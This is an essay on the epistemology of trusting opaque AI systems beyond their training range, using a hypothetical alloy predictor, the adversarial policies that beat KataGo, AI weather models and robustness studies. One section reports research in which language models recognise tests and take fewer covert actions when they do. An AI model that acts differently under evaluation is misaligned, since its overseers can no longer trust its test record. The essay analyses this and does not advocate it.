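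Goldman compared "justified" with vague words, and a vague threshold might seem to remove the second and third objections. Frise replies that a single belief could still decide whether a process was definitely reliable. This is true, but the same is true of any vague word. If there is a point at which a car becomes definitely expensive, one more euro can take it past that point, and people don't conclude that price is irrelevant to whether a car is expensive.

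In *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, Tolly (2019) argues that Frise has not found a new reason to reject reliabilism. He holds that principled and reasonable time limits answer Frise's argument if it uses only plausible premises. Reliabilists have no clear answer to other readings of the argument, but he thinks those readings rely on controversial premises that either lack support or reopen old disputes. The deduction about the future resembles an old dispute, because the person making it, like Roxanne with her petrol gauge, seems to learn too much from too little. Reliabilists who can explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning may be able to explain this too. A related objection is that perception makes it too easy to conclude that nothing is deceiving us now. Frise distinguishes his objection from this one because his concerns the distant past and future.

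A reliabilist could also try to avoid choosing dates by treating reliability as a propensity, which seemed the better reading for the engineer. Frise considers two versions. If a propensity depends on how a process performs across many possible worlds, reliabilists need dates for those worlds too. If it is a basic probability that connects the evidence with the belief, they need no dates, but people could discover it only by watching how the process performs over some period. The engineer is already in that position, because A and B are claims about the system's propensity with larger alloys and she has to judge between them from its performance with smaller ones. Even if Tolly is right that reliabilists can choose their dates well, the choice settles only which predictions count towards reliability, not how the unchecked ones will turn out.

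### What a random sample guarantees

Inside the training range, Q has a much better chance of being projected reliably than Goodman's rule allowed. In *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, Thorn and Schurz (2024) describe ideal conditions for induction and ask which predicates people can project reliably under them, rather than trying to list the predicates suitable for induction.

The first condition is random sampling, which means that every possible sample of a given size has the same chance of being drawn. The second is domain stability, which means that the objects would have had the same intrinsic properties whichever of them were sampled. A property is intrinsic if having it depends only on the object and its parts, as being a cube does. Being in the sample is not intrinsic, because it depends on how the object is related to other things.

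Induction works under these conditions for a mathematical reason. The great majority of large samples from any collection contain roughly the same proportion of objects with a given property as the whole collection does, so a large random sample probably does too. Thorn and Schurz simulated drawing 100 objects from 10,000, a million times for each possible frequency of a property. The proportion in the sample differed from the proportion in the whole by less than four percentage points on average, even in the least favourable case, where half the objects had the property.

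They then tested a relative of grue, a property an object has if it is in the sample and green, or outside the sample and not green. If all 10,000 objects are green, all 100 objects in the sample have this property and the other 9,900 do not. The sample proportion is 100% and the true proportion is 1%, so the projection is wrong by 99 percentage points. Green behaves differently because the draw affects which objects have the grue-like property but not which objects are green.

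This explanation applies just as well to a gerrymandered property with no history in human language as to a natural one. The property in Thorn and Schurz's simulation was a set of objects that the computer had picked at random and that had nothing else in common. Thorn and Schurz add that the result would have been the same if someone had chosen the objects to be as different as possible, provided that the sample was drawn independently of the set.

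This helps the engineers distinguish Q from Q*. They couldn't reject Q* for having a date in its definition, because Q might contain a hidden switch too. But they know what information the system receives. If it receives only the recipe, then Q depends only on what the alloy is made of and, unlike Q*, cannot contain a switch that depends on the date or on whether somebody has tested the alloy. So the engineers can tell that Q is intrinsic and Q* is not, without learning what Q is. If the system also received the date or the order number, they could no longer be sure of this.

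Thorn and Schurz admit that actual sampling probably never meets their conditions exactly, and the alloy firm's sampling could be far from meeting them. Suppose the laboratory cools its test castings slowly and the factory cools its parts fast, which makes some of the parts brittle. An alloy would then be stronger because it was in the sample, and the 98% would be misleading even for two-metal parts. Software that behaved differently when it detected a test would cause the same problem.

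An example by the philosopher Eric Johannesson raises a more theoretical difficulty. A device turns every whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 into either 0 or 1. Somebody draws 1,000 numbers at random and finds that all their outputs fit a function f. Another function, f*, matches f on those 1,000 numbers and gives the opposite output for every other number. Thorn and Schurz conclude that the sample supports neither function unless we already have some idea of which functions the device is likely to compute. This is like the choice between A and B, except that the switch now comes at the edge of the sample itself. The difficulty therefore seems to threaten the firm's conclusions about two-metal alloys as well.

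A statistician might reply that nobody would have thought of f* before the draw, because its definition depends on which numbers came up. This reply seems right for the alloy system, which made its predictions before anyone loaded the alloys, so nobody could have fitted them to the results. With a random sample, then, the 2.6% bound on its error rate holds. Thorn and Schurz's discussion leaves out when f was chosen, although that timing is why the firm can trust its record inside the range.

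None of this applies outside the range. The result concerns the collection the firm sampled from, and a six-metal alloy had no chance of being in that sample. Domain stability doesn't help either, because it only ensures that testing some alloys leaves the others unchanged, not that the others are similar to the tested ones. The engineer therefore has no assurance that the system is accurate with six metals, but also no evidence that it is inaccurate.

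### Where natural properties help

Natural properties do have an advantage when samples are small. Thorn and Schurz simulated collections of a million objects, each with four measurable qualities, which clustered around eight prototypes in the way that animals cluster into species. They sorted the objects into eight categories by two methods. One cut the range of a single quality into eight equal slices, ignoring the clusters. The other grouped the sampled objects by overall similarity. With small samples, the similarity-based categories gave more accurate estimates of each category's share of the whole collection. The difference was small and faded as the samples grew. Thorn and Schurz tried only one unnatural way of sorting, so the result is suggestive at most.

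If Q picks out a real kind of alloy, the 100 results for four metals may be somewhat stronger evidence than their number suggests. A real kind might also give the engineer her best chance of reliable predictions for six metals, because the same features could make an alloy strong however many metals it has. But her record is poor evidence that Q picks out a real kind. A flexible system with plenty of training data can find a patchwork of unrelated rules that works well for alloys of up to four metals, and it could score as high there as a system that had found the real cause of strength.

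She might learn a little more from the amount of training data. A patchwork usually takes many examples to get right, so if the system had reached 98% after training on only 200 alloys, it would be more likely to have found something simple and general than if it had trained on 200 million. This inference goes beyond what Thorn and Schurz tested, and a simple rule can also stop working at five metals. A small training set would be a reason to raise the prior probability of A, but she would have to decide by how much.

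### A bound on the error for new cases

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well trained systems do on new data, has a counterpart to this argument. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + D + λ

where D measures how far apart the two distributions of cases are, and λ measures whether any single rule could do well on both. Both terms depend on the family of rules from which training selected the system. For a neural network, this family contains every rule that the network could follow if its internal numbers were set differently.

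Two rules in the family may disagree more often about the new alloys than about the old ones, or less often. D is the largest difference between these two rates of disagreement for any pair of rules. The firm can estimate D from recipes alone, because it can compare the rules' predictions without casting anything. λ is the smallest sum that any single rule in the family gives when its error rate on the old alloys is added to its error rate on the new ones.

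The proof uses the same reasoning as the comparison between two versions of the system. Let r be the rule with the smallest total, λ = a + b, where a is the share of old alloys it gets wrong and b is the share of new ones it gets wrong. The system is wrong about 2% of the old alloys. Wherever the system and r disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree about at most 2% + a of the old alloys. By the definition of D, they disagree about at most 2% + a + D of the new ones. Since r is wrong about a share b of the new alloys, the system is wrong about at most 2% + a + D + b = 2% + D + λ of them.

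Suppose the family is simple enough that D is 10% for six-metal alloys. The system's error rate on them is then at most 12% + λ. If hypothesis A is true, the system errs on 2% of the old alloys and 12% of the new ones, so λ is at most 14% and the bound is at most 26%. If B is true, the system errs on half of the new alloys, so λ must be at least 38%. The other two terms are the same under both hypotheses, and the firm can estimate them from its record and a list of recipes. But it can't measure λ without finding out how some six-metal alloys behave.

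A richer family doesn't remove the difficulty. A large neural network could probably follow either of two rules that agree about every alloy of up to four metals and disagree about every larger one. D would then be 100%, which would make the bound useless, because no error rate can exceed 100%. λ may well be tiny, because some rule in such a family probably fits both groups of alloys, but the firm can't know whether training found that rule or one that works only for alloys of up to four metals.

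## What happened when systems with strong records left their range

The firm's record favours neither hypothesis about alloys of six metals, so the engineer needs other evidence. People have tried other opaque systems with excellent records on new kinds of case. Some did almost as well as before and some failed badly. If she knew which changes had caused the failures, she could set better prior odds on hypothesis A, that her system is wrong about only 12% of alloys with more than four metals.

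### Go: a weak opponent beats a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It evaluates positions with a neural network and looks ahead before each move. Programmers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines, and KataGo plays better with more visits.

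In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

The attacker's first successful method depended on the scoring rules. KataGo would pass while enemy stones were still standing in its territory. Passing can end the game, and under the rules for computer Go, KataGo then got no points for that territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without lookahead. This looks like a technicality, and once KataGo was barred from passing early, the attacker lost all of 1,000 games.

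Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, but it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then captures the ring. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

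A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical lost game and often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

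David Wu, who develops KataGo, has suggested a reason. The network passes information between neighbouring points, so it may count a group's liberties by adding up totals from stone to stone. This gives the right number in a branching group, but in a ring it can count the same liberties repeatedly and make the group look safer than it is. If Wu is right, the network uses a quantity that equals the number of liberties in nearly all ordinary games and exceeds it in large rings. The engineers have the same worry about Q, which could match the real cause of strength throughout their record and differ from it elsewhere.

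KataGo's record was still a good guide to ordinary games. Suppose a large ring decides one ordinary game in 5,000 and KataGo loses every such game. This adds only 0.02 percentage points to its loss rate, and a test of 1,000 games has an 82% chance of including no such game. Error bounds based on a random sample still hold for ordinary games, but they don't apply when an opponent picks the positions. The attacker's games also used the usual board and legal moves, so no one could have told from a general description of them that KataGo had left its range.

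### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each repaired system:

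| Repair | How the new attacker won | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Capturing a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Capturing a ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | Accepting two stones that KataGo needlessly gave away | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Capturing a ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Capturing a ring | 65,536 | 42% |
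| The same, with a separately trained attacker | Capturing a ring | 512 | 81% |
| The same, with a separately trained attacker | Capturing a ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| A vision transformer | Capturing a ring | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.)

The transformer's losses are evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that attributes the weakness to the network's design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so it doesn't learn to build these rings or to defend them.

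The repairs did make attacks harder, and attackers needed more resources. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had already met. New attackers succeeded by changing the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. Human players find these differences subtle and defend about equally well against all the versions, because understanding one such ring is enough to understand the others. KataGo seems to learn them more or less one at a time. So if the alloy firm found a bad prediction and retrained the system on that alloy and its neighbours, the firm could not assume that it had fixed the predictions for every alloy an engineer would regard as similar.

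KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Some analysts had thought a human would need six stones. Shin won the last game by quietly securing territory, a normal way to play, and he had said before the match that nobody can currently beat such programs in an even game, as IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports. Three games is also a very small sample, since a player with only a one in five chance of winning each game would win at least two of them about 10% of the time.

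The firm has no opponent looking for the system's weaknesses, as a player in a game does, but it can produce a similar effect by using the system to search for new alloys. Suppose it screens a million recipes for one that can bear an extreme load. Only 1,000 of them could, and the system misjudges 1% of the good recipes and 1% of the bad ones. It therefore approves 990 good recipes and 9,990 bad ones. The system is still right about 99% of the million recipes, but the firm will build parts only from those it approves, and 91% of those are bad.

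### Weather more extreme than any in the training data

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can choose which weather a system learns from. Many AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained several versions of one such model, FourCastNet, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data. Another was trained without any tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five categories. Others were trained without these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

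All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather overall. But the version trained on no storm above Category 2 couldn't forecast Category 5 storms accurately, so it hadn't learned to extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones. The versions trained without strong storms from a single ocean had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from storms in other oceans. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, since the model's inputs implicitly contain information about the region.

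This resembles the engineer's choice between hypotheses A and B, except that here the answer is known. A forecaster who knew only the overall accuracy of these versions could not have told which would fail on the strongest storms.

A second study by Sun and colleagues, due to appear in *Science Advances*, found the same pattern in a real event. In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai about twice as much rain as any storm in that region in the training data. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecast it accurately eight days ahead, while another AI model, FuXi, predicted too little rain. The researchers attribute GraphCast's success to training data on comparable or heavier storms elsewhere in the world, an effect they call translocation. They found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms.

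Physics-based forecasting still seems to help when no place has a precedent for an event's strength. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with the European weather centre's main physics-based forecast. The AI models had larger errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, although such models are often more accurate for ordinary weather. They also predicted too few records, and the more the weather exceeded the old record, the larger their errors were.

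A case can be unusual without being extreme. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined the paths that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted for tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather did better overall than the physics-based models, but worse on the rare storms that suddenly change direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Someone who had read only the overall score would have trusted it most when a forecast of the path matters a great deal and the storm does not simply continue on its course.

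The latest results are more favourable. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. Two of them had versions built for operational use, and these improved on conventional forecasts in several respects. Their advantage over the European centre's physics-based forecasts was even larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. (The comparison used a score that rewards forecasters for putting high probability close to what happens.)

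This doesn't contradict the work on record-breaking events. Most cyclones don't break records, and decades of data contain many like them, so a cyclone can be dangerous and still be well inside the training range. The 178 storms are good evidence for trusting these models with the next ordinary cyclone, but weaker evidence for trusting them with one stronger than any so far.

The study also shows how hard it can be to find an independent check. Its operational models predicted storm intensities with much the same distribution as ERA5, even after further training on a different dataset. But ERA5's coarse grid tends to make the most violent storms look weaker than they were. A model that has learned this error looks better when researchers compare its forecasts with ERA5 than with the storms themselves. So it helps that *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* also uses best-track data, the positions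 and strengths that weather agencies settle on after a storm.

The advantage of physics-based models in forecasting record-breaking weather gives some support to Duede's distinction between simulations and neural networks, because forecasters have reasons to expect a simulation's equations to hold in a hotter heatwave than any before. The support is limited because physics-based models also contain rough approximations, for clouds for example, that people have adjusted to fit past weather. An opaque model could in principle learn something that holds more widely than those approximations, but the ones tested so far haven't done so on records.

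### Systems that score the same and differ elsewhere

Duede's complaint that training can produce many models with equal scores and different behaviour comes from a well-known paper by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of systems that differed only in arbitrary details, such as the random numbers from which training began. Within each group, the systems did about equally well on new data from the same source as their training data, but differed much more when the data changed. Image classifiers with nearly identical scores on clear photographs had noticeably different scores on pixelated ones, and systems that looked for eye disease in photographs diverged on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training.

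D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many such systems and the data do not determine which. If the alloy system's training was underspecified, whether it works for six metals may depend on a random number used in training.

The problem is not specific to the design of the 2020 networks, which are now obsolete, and later researchers have tried to measure it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models on the same data while forcing them to solve the task in different ways. The more such models there are, the further the task is from having a unique solution, and the less anyone should trust a single one of them on new kinds of cases. The method also finds useful features that ordinary training overlooks. But identifying the right solution requires further information about the task, and the firm has none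 about six-metal alloys.

The firm could still learn something from a simple version of this idea. Suppose it trains a second system with different random numbers, and the two have equal records on alloys of up to four metals. It then gives both the recipes for 10,000 six-metal alloys. If they disagree about 3,000, at least one is wrong each time, so their error rates on these alloys add up to at least 30%, and the worse system is wrong at least 15% of the time. The firm would then know, without casting any of the alloys, that hypothesis A is false for at least one of the systems.

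When the two systems disagree about an alloy, at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreements give the firm a minimum number of errors. If the systems agree about every alloy, the firm learns much less, because they may share mistakes, and their agreement doesn't limit how many.

### When the record carried over

Despite the failures described so far, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a system's record is often a good guide to its performance outside the training range. They compared the accuracy of each of a wide range of image classifiers on data like its training data with its accuracy on data from elsewhere. The new data included fresh versions of two standard collections of pictures, objects in altered poses, satellite images, and wildlife photographs.

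On these tasks, the classifiers' accuracy on the old pictures was strongly correlated with their accuracy on the new ones. If you plot one against the other on a suitable scale, the classifiers lie close to a line, regardless of their design, training time or amount of training data. A buyer choosing a classifier for the new pictures could therefore take the one that did best on the old ones.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test pictures for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures than on the old ones. The best classifiers on the old pictures were generally the best on the new ones too. The engineer wants to know how often a classifier will be wrong, and the old scores were a poor guide to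 that, although they were a good guide to which classifier to choose.

Miller and colleagues also reported that the correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of pictures and for microscope images of tissue from a different hospital. D'Amour and colleagues saw equal systems diverge in similar cases, namely pixelated photographs and a new type of camera. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Systems with equal scores tend to stay equal when new pictures differ from old ones roughly as one photographer's pictures differ from another's, but they may not when the process that records the pictures changes.

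Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the correlation can turn negative, so that systems with better records do worse on new data. Wrong labels in some of the training data, together with "nuisance" features that have nothing to do with the right answer, can be enough to cause this. For a simple kind of classifier, they proved that errors on new data must then be large under certain conditions. The alloy laboratory could meet both conditions without noticing if it occasionally recorded a result wrongly and its recipes included harmless trace elements. A flexible system could use the trace elements to reproduce the laboratory's mistakes, and would then go wrong on a new supplier's metal that contained different trace elements.

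The correlation might still let the firm estimate the system's error rate on six-metal alloys. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to lie on a line too, with about the same slope and position. The firm can measure agreement from recipes alone, without knowing any right answers. Suppose it trains many versions of its system and finds that pairs which agree on 98% of the alloys in the tested range agree on 90% of six-metal alloys. If accuracy follows the same line, a version with 98% accuracy in the tested range will have 90% accuracy on six-metal alloys.

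Even with this estimate, the firm can't measure λ, the unknown term in Ben-David's bound, without casting six-metal alloys. The estimate depends on the assumption that accuracy follows the agreement line, and the firm would have to cast some alloys to check that. Using the method here means generalizing from image classifiers and similar systems to the alloy system. If all the firm's versions had learned the same wrong rule, they would agree with each other and the estimate would be far too high.

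Separately trained systems can share a mistake, as happened with Go programs. Tseng and colleagues list five strong programs besides KataGo, all from other developers, that are vulnerable to the attack on rings. If someone had checked KataGo's evaluation of a ring against those of the other programs, their agreement would have wrongly suggested that the evaluation was correct.

Still, work like that of Miller and colleagues supplies the kind of evidence that was missing when the engineer compared her system with a metallurgist. The firm could trust a metallurgist with six-metal alloys because it had watched forty others make the same move. Miller and colleagues tested many image classifiers on both old and new pictures, which gives developers a similar basis for trusting the next classifier on a similar move. Nobody has done this for alloys, so an engineer who relied on the image results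 would have to argue that adding two metals is more like photographing new animals than like changing the camera.

### Systems that recognize a test

In all these cases, testing a system did not change its behaviour. KataGo, for example, plays the same way whether or not researchers are testing it. But some language models can often recognize a test from the wording of the task, and they sometimes act differently when they do.

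In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a user needs. OpenAI's model o3 took such actions in 13% of the tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the reasoning that the models write before answering often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it described the situation as a test and more frequent if it did not. They couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

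Anthropic reported a related finding in the same month in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document that describes the model's capabilities and risks. In about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal activity they associated with recognizing tests, bad behaviour became more frequent in some cases.

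This breaks domain stability, the condition that objects would have had the same properties whether or not they were in the sample. It is a more serious problem than a small sample, because a longer record of the same tests doesn't help. If the model recognizes a share r of the tests and never misbehaves in those, and u is its rate of misbehaviour in the others, then the testers will observe a rate of

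(1 − r) × u

Suppose they observe 0.4%. If the model recognized none of the tests, u is 0.4% as well. If it recognized 80% of them, u is 2%, and this would be the better estimate for ordinary use. If it recognized all of them, the record says nothing about ordinary use. The testers can't easily find r, since a model may recognize a test without writing so. (The error could also go the other way, if a model mistook ordinary use for a test and behaved better there than its makers had any reason to expect.)

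These findings concern a model's conduct and don't show that models answer factual questions less accurately outside tests. But they do show that when a system can pick up cues about its surroundings, trusting its record also requires reason to think it behaves the same way in tests and in use. The alloy system receives only a recipe, so it can't distinguish a test from an order as long as the laboratory's recipes look like the factory's. A general language model might be able to if an engineer sent it the same question in an email that mentioned a customer and a deadline.

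### Which departures did harm

Systems came closest to matching their records when the new cases were unfamiliar in one respect but closely resembled some of the training data, as with storms in a different ocean and Dubai's rain. Error rates usually rose even then, as they did for the new ImageNet pictures, but the systems remained useful and the better ones still outperformed the others.

The AI weather models did worse when a quantity went beyond anything in their training data, and they tended to underestimate how extreme it was. They also did worse on storms that took unusual paths, even storms of ordinary strength. A change in how data was recorded, such as a new camera, had less predictable effects, because systems that had looked identical could then perform differently. By far the worst failures came when someone searched for cases that a system would get wrong. Such a search took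 KataGo from beating every human to losing almost every game, though neither the rules nor its network had changed.

The six-metal alloy could be a case like the new ocean or one like the strongest storms. If an alloy's strength depends mostly on how its metals interact in pairs, her alloy only rearranges familiar interactions. If it depends on four or more metals acting together, her alloy is mostly new. The firm can count how many of the alloy's combinations are familiar without knowing what Q is. Her six metals form 15 pairs, 20 triples and 15 sets of four. If the firm picked the combinations in its record at random from thirty metals and never tested the same triple or set of four twice, the record probably includes all of her pairs, about two of her triples and none of her sets of four.

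## Whether human induction is better founded than the machine's

The firm's metallurgists haven't seen those sets of four metals tested either. A metallurgist who predicts how the six-metal alloy will behave will use terms such as "hardness" and "grain size", which people have checked only on metals already made. The engineer could ask why a limited record should count against Q but not against the metallurgists.

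Her question leads to an argument from parity:

1. The record of Q comes from a limited range of alloys.
2. Suppose that a limited range is reason enough not to project a predicate to cases outside it.
3. The record of every human predicate also comes from a limited range, since people have examined only some things, in some places, up to now.
4. So people should not project any predicate to anything new.

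Almost nobody accepts the last line, so almost everybody has to reject the second line. The likelihood ratio of 1 also arises in human induction, since the green emeralds found so far are exactly as probable whether the next one will be green or blue.

The argument removes one reason for refusing to trust the system with six metals, but it doesn't show that anyone may trust it. Someone who still refuses can look for another reason that applies to Q but not to "hardness". The argument also treats all limits alike. An emerald dug up tomorrow is new only in its date, and we have plenty of evidence that dates make no difference to stones. The engineer's own table, however, suggests that the number of metals does affect the system. But people gathered the evidence about dates by generalizing with human predicates, so we can't use it to explain why those predicates deserved trust in the first place.

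### What natural selection favoured

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connects Goodman's puzzle to people's innate flair for natural kinds. He adds that our sense of similarity, so far as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for simple inductions to succeed, presumably comes from natural selection (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). We are descended from people who took one poisonous berry as a warning about others that looked like it, because they tended to survive and people who grouped berries in some grue-like way did not.

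Biologists reached this explanation by induction, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts induction altogether. It is also weaker than it first seems. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes it as a pragmatic reason to rely on the groupings that come naturally to us, and such a reason leaves open whether other predicates would work equally well.

The evolutionary explanation covers only things that affected our ancestors' survival. Being able to see which six-metal alloys are alike, or how a protein folds, would not have helped them have more children. Two grey bars of metal look the same to us even if one will crack, and there was no selection pressure to correct this.

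Even for everyday things, selection favours useful judgments over true ones. Suppose running from a rustle in the grass takes an animal one unit of effort, and ignoring a predator does it as much harm as losing 100 units. The animal does best to run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. It could then be wrong about nearly 99 rustles in every 100 and still be well adapted, but no reliabilist would call its belief that a predator is there justified.

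Quine thought that this inherited sense of similarity changes as a person grows up, and that science later replaces it with standards based on theory. People once grouped whales with fish, but zoologists now group them with cows. Metallurgists judge alloys alike by their crystal structure rather than their appearance. They kept the terms that predicted well and dropped the others, so "hardness" owes its place not to evolution but to a record of successful prediction, which Q also has.

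### The machine's pedigree

Q is also the result of a kind of selection. A neural network typically starts training with arbitrary numbers, and the training procedure keeps changing them in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. The final numbers are ones that predicted the training data well.

| | Innate sense of similarity | Terms of metallurgy | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What selection rewarded | Survival and reproduction | Success in predicting, explaining and making things | Accurate predictions |
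| The cases it worked on | Things that mattered to our ancestors | Metals of many kinds, measured in many ways | Alloys of two, three and four metals |

For alloys of up to four metals, Q has a better pedigree than our innate sense of similarity, because training rewarded accuracy directly and used the right kind of object. (For a random sample from inside the range it doesn't even need one, since Thorn and Schurz found that such a sample supports projecting properties with no natural unity at all.)

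Q compares less favorably with "hardness". It has been used to answer only one question about one range of alloys, whereas metallurgists have used "hardness" to predict how metals wear, scratch and cut, including metals that didn't exist when they adopted the term. If the term had failed on the new metals, they would have restricted it or given it up.

This difference comes from the variety of the tests, not from who holds the concept. Either kind of selection can produce a concept that fails just outside the cases that shaped it. Evolution shaped young birds, yet a cardboard beak can fool them, and KataGo misjudged rings of stones even after playing an enormous number of games against itself. A human term that chemists had tried on only one family of compounds would be no better founded than Q, and an opaque concept that had kept working across many new ranges of cases would be better founded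 than most human ones.

### Defending induction by induction

All of this assumes that past success is evidence of future success. David Hume questioned this assumption, arguing that nobody can justify induction by its past success because the argument would itself be an induction.

James Van Cleve defended that argument in *Reliability, Justification, and the Problem of Induction* (1984). In outline it has one premise and a conclusion:

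- Most of the inductions that people have made from true premises had true conclusions.
- So most inductions from true premises have true conclusions.

Van Cleve's argument is rule-circular, which means that it reaches its conclusion by using the rule whose reliability the conclusion asserts. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, or if nobody could be justified in believing a premise without already being justified in believing the conclusion. Van Cleve's argument isn't premise-circular, because its premise is only about the past. For a reliabilist, an inference can justify a belief as long as its rule is reliable, whether or not the person knows that it is. So if induction is reliable, the argument justifies the belief that it is. Alston took a similar view in 1986 about using perception to defend perception.

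The philosopher Wesley Salmon had already shown in 1957 how easily a bad rule can receive the same kind of support. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) repeats his example of counter-induction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has happened so far. Counter-induction has failed in the past, so by counter-induction it will succeed in the future. Van Cleve can reply that this argument justifies nothing because counter-induction is unreliable. He can add that his own argument took a risk that Roxanne did not take with her petrol gauge, since people might have found that most of their past inductions had failed.

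Suppose someone adopts the system's way of generalizing as her own rule and projects whatever the system projects, even about how well the rule will do. She can then repeat Van Cleve's argument almost word for word: most inferences by this rule have had true conclusions, so, by the same rule, most such inferences will have true conclusions. If the rule is reliable, her belief that it is reliable is justified.

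A grue-user can make the same argument. Before time t, his predictions that the next emerald will be grue come true exactly as often as our predictions that it will be green. He expects future emeralds to be grue too, so he expects his predictions to keep coming true and concludes that his rule is reliable. His premise is as true as ours, and his argument ran the same risk. Van Cleve can say that the grue-user is unjustified because his rule will fail after t. The grue-user will say the same about us, and until t neither side can point to an observation that the other didn't also predict.

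The user of the alien method can therefore borrow the defence, but it helps only people whose method is already reliable, and they can't use it to find out whether theirs is. It doesn't help someone with a definite reason for doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that if you have reason to think a source unreliable, you can't regain your justification with an argument that relies on that source. The engineer has such a reason to doubt the method with six metals, because its error rate had already reached 12% with four.

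### Following whichever method has done best

Nobody can prove in advance that induction will be reliable, so Schurz, following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, tries to prove the more modest claim that no other method would do better. Reichenbach argued that induction will find nature's regularities if there are any, and that no method will succeed if there are none. The second claim is wrong, because a clairvoyant could predict even a completely irregular world.

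Schurz's remedy, which he calls meta-induction, is to apply induction to methods instead of events. If a clairvoyant has the best record, people can follow the clairvoyant. A person needs access to each method's predictions and results but "need not understand" the method they follow, so an opaque system qualifies just as a metallurgist does.

The mathematics comes from machine learning. In each round, K methods predict an event, for instance by giving a number between 0 (the alloy will crack) and 1 (it will hold). Once people know the outcome, each method receives a loss between 0 and 1, such as the distance between its prediction and the outcome. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the methods' predictions, and gives a method whose total loss so far is L a weight in proportion to

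e^(−ηL)

where η is a positive number that controls how fast she shifts her weight towards the successful methods. If she knows in advance that there will be n rounds and chooses η well, then

her average loss ≤ average loss of the best method + √( ln K / 2n )

Her regret is the difference between her loss and the best method's. With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the last term is √(2.303 / 2,000), or about 0.034. This bound holds for every sequence of events, including one that an enemy has designed to mislead her. If she doesn't know how many rounds there will be, she has to lower η as she goes. Schurz's simpler bound for that case, 1.77 × √(ln K / n), comes to 0.085.

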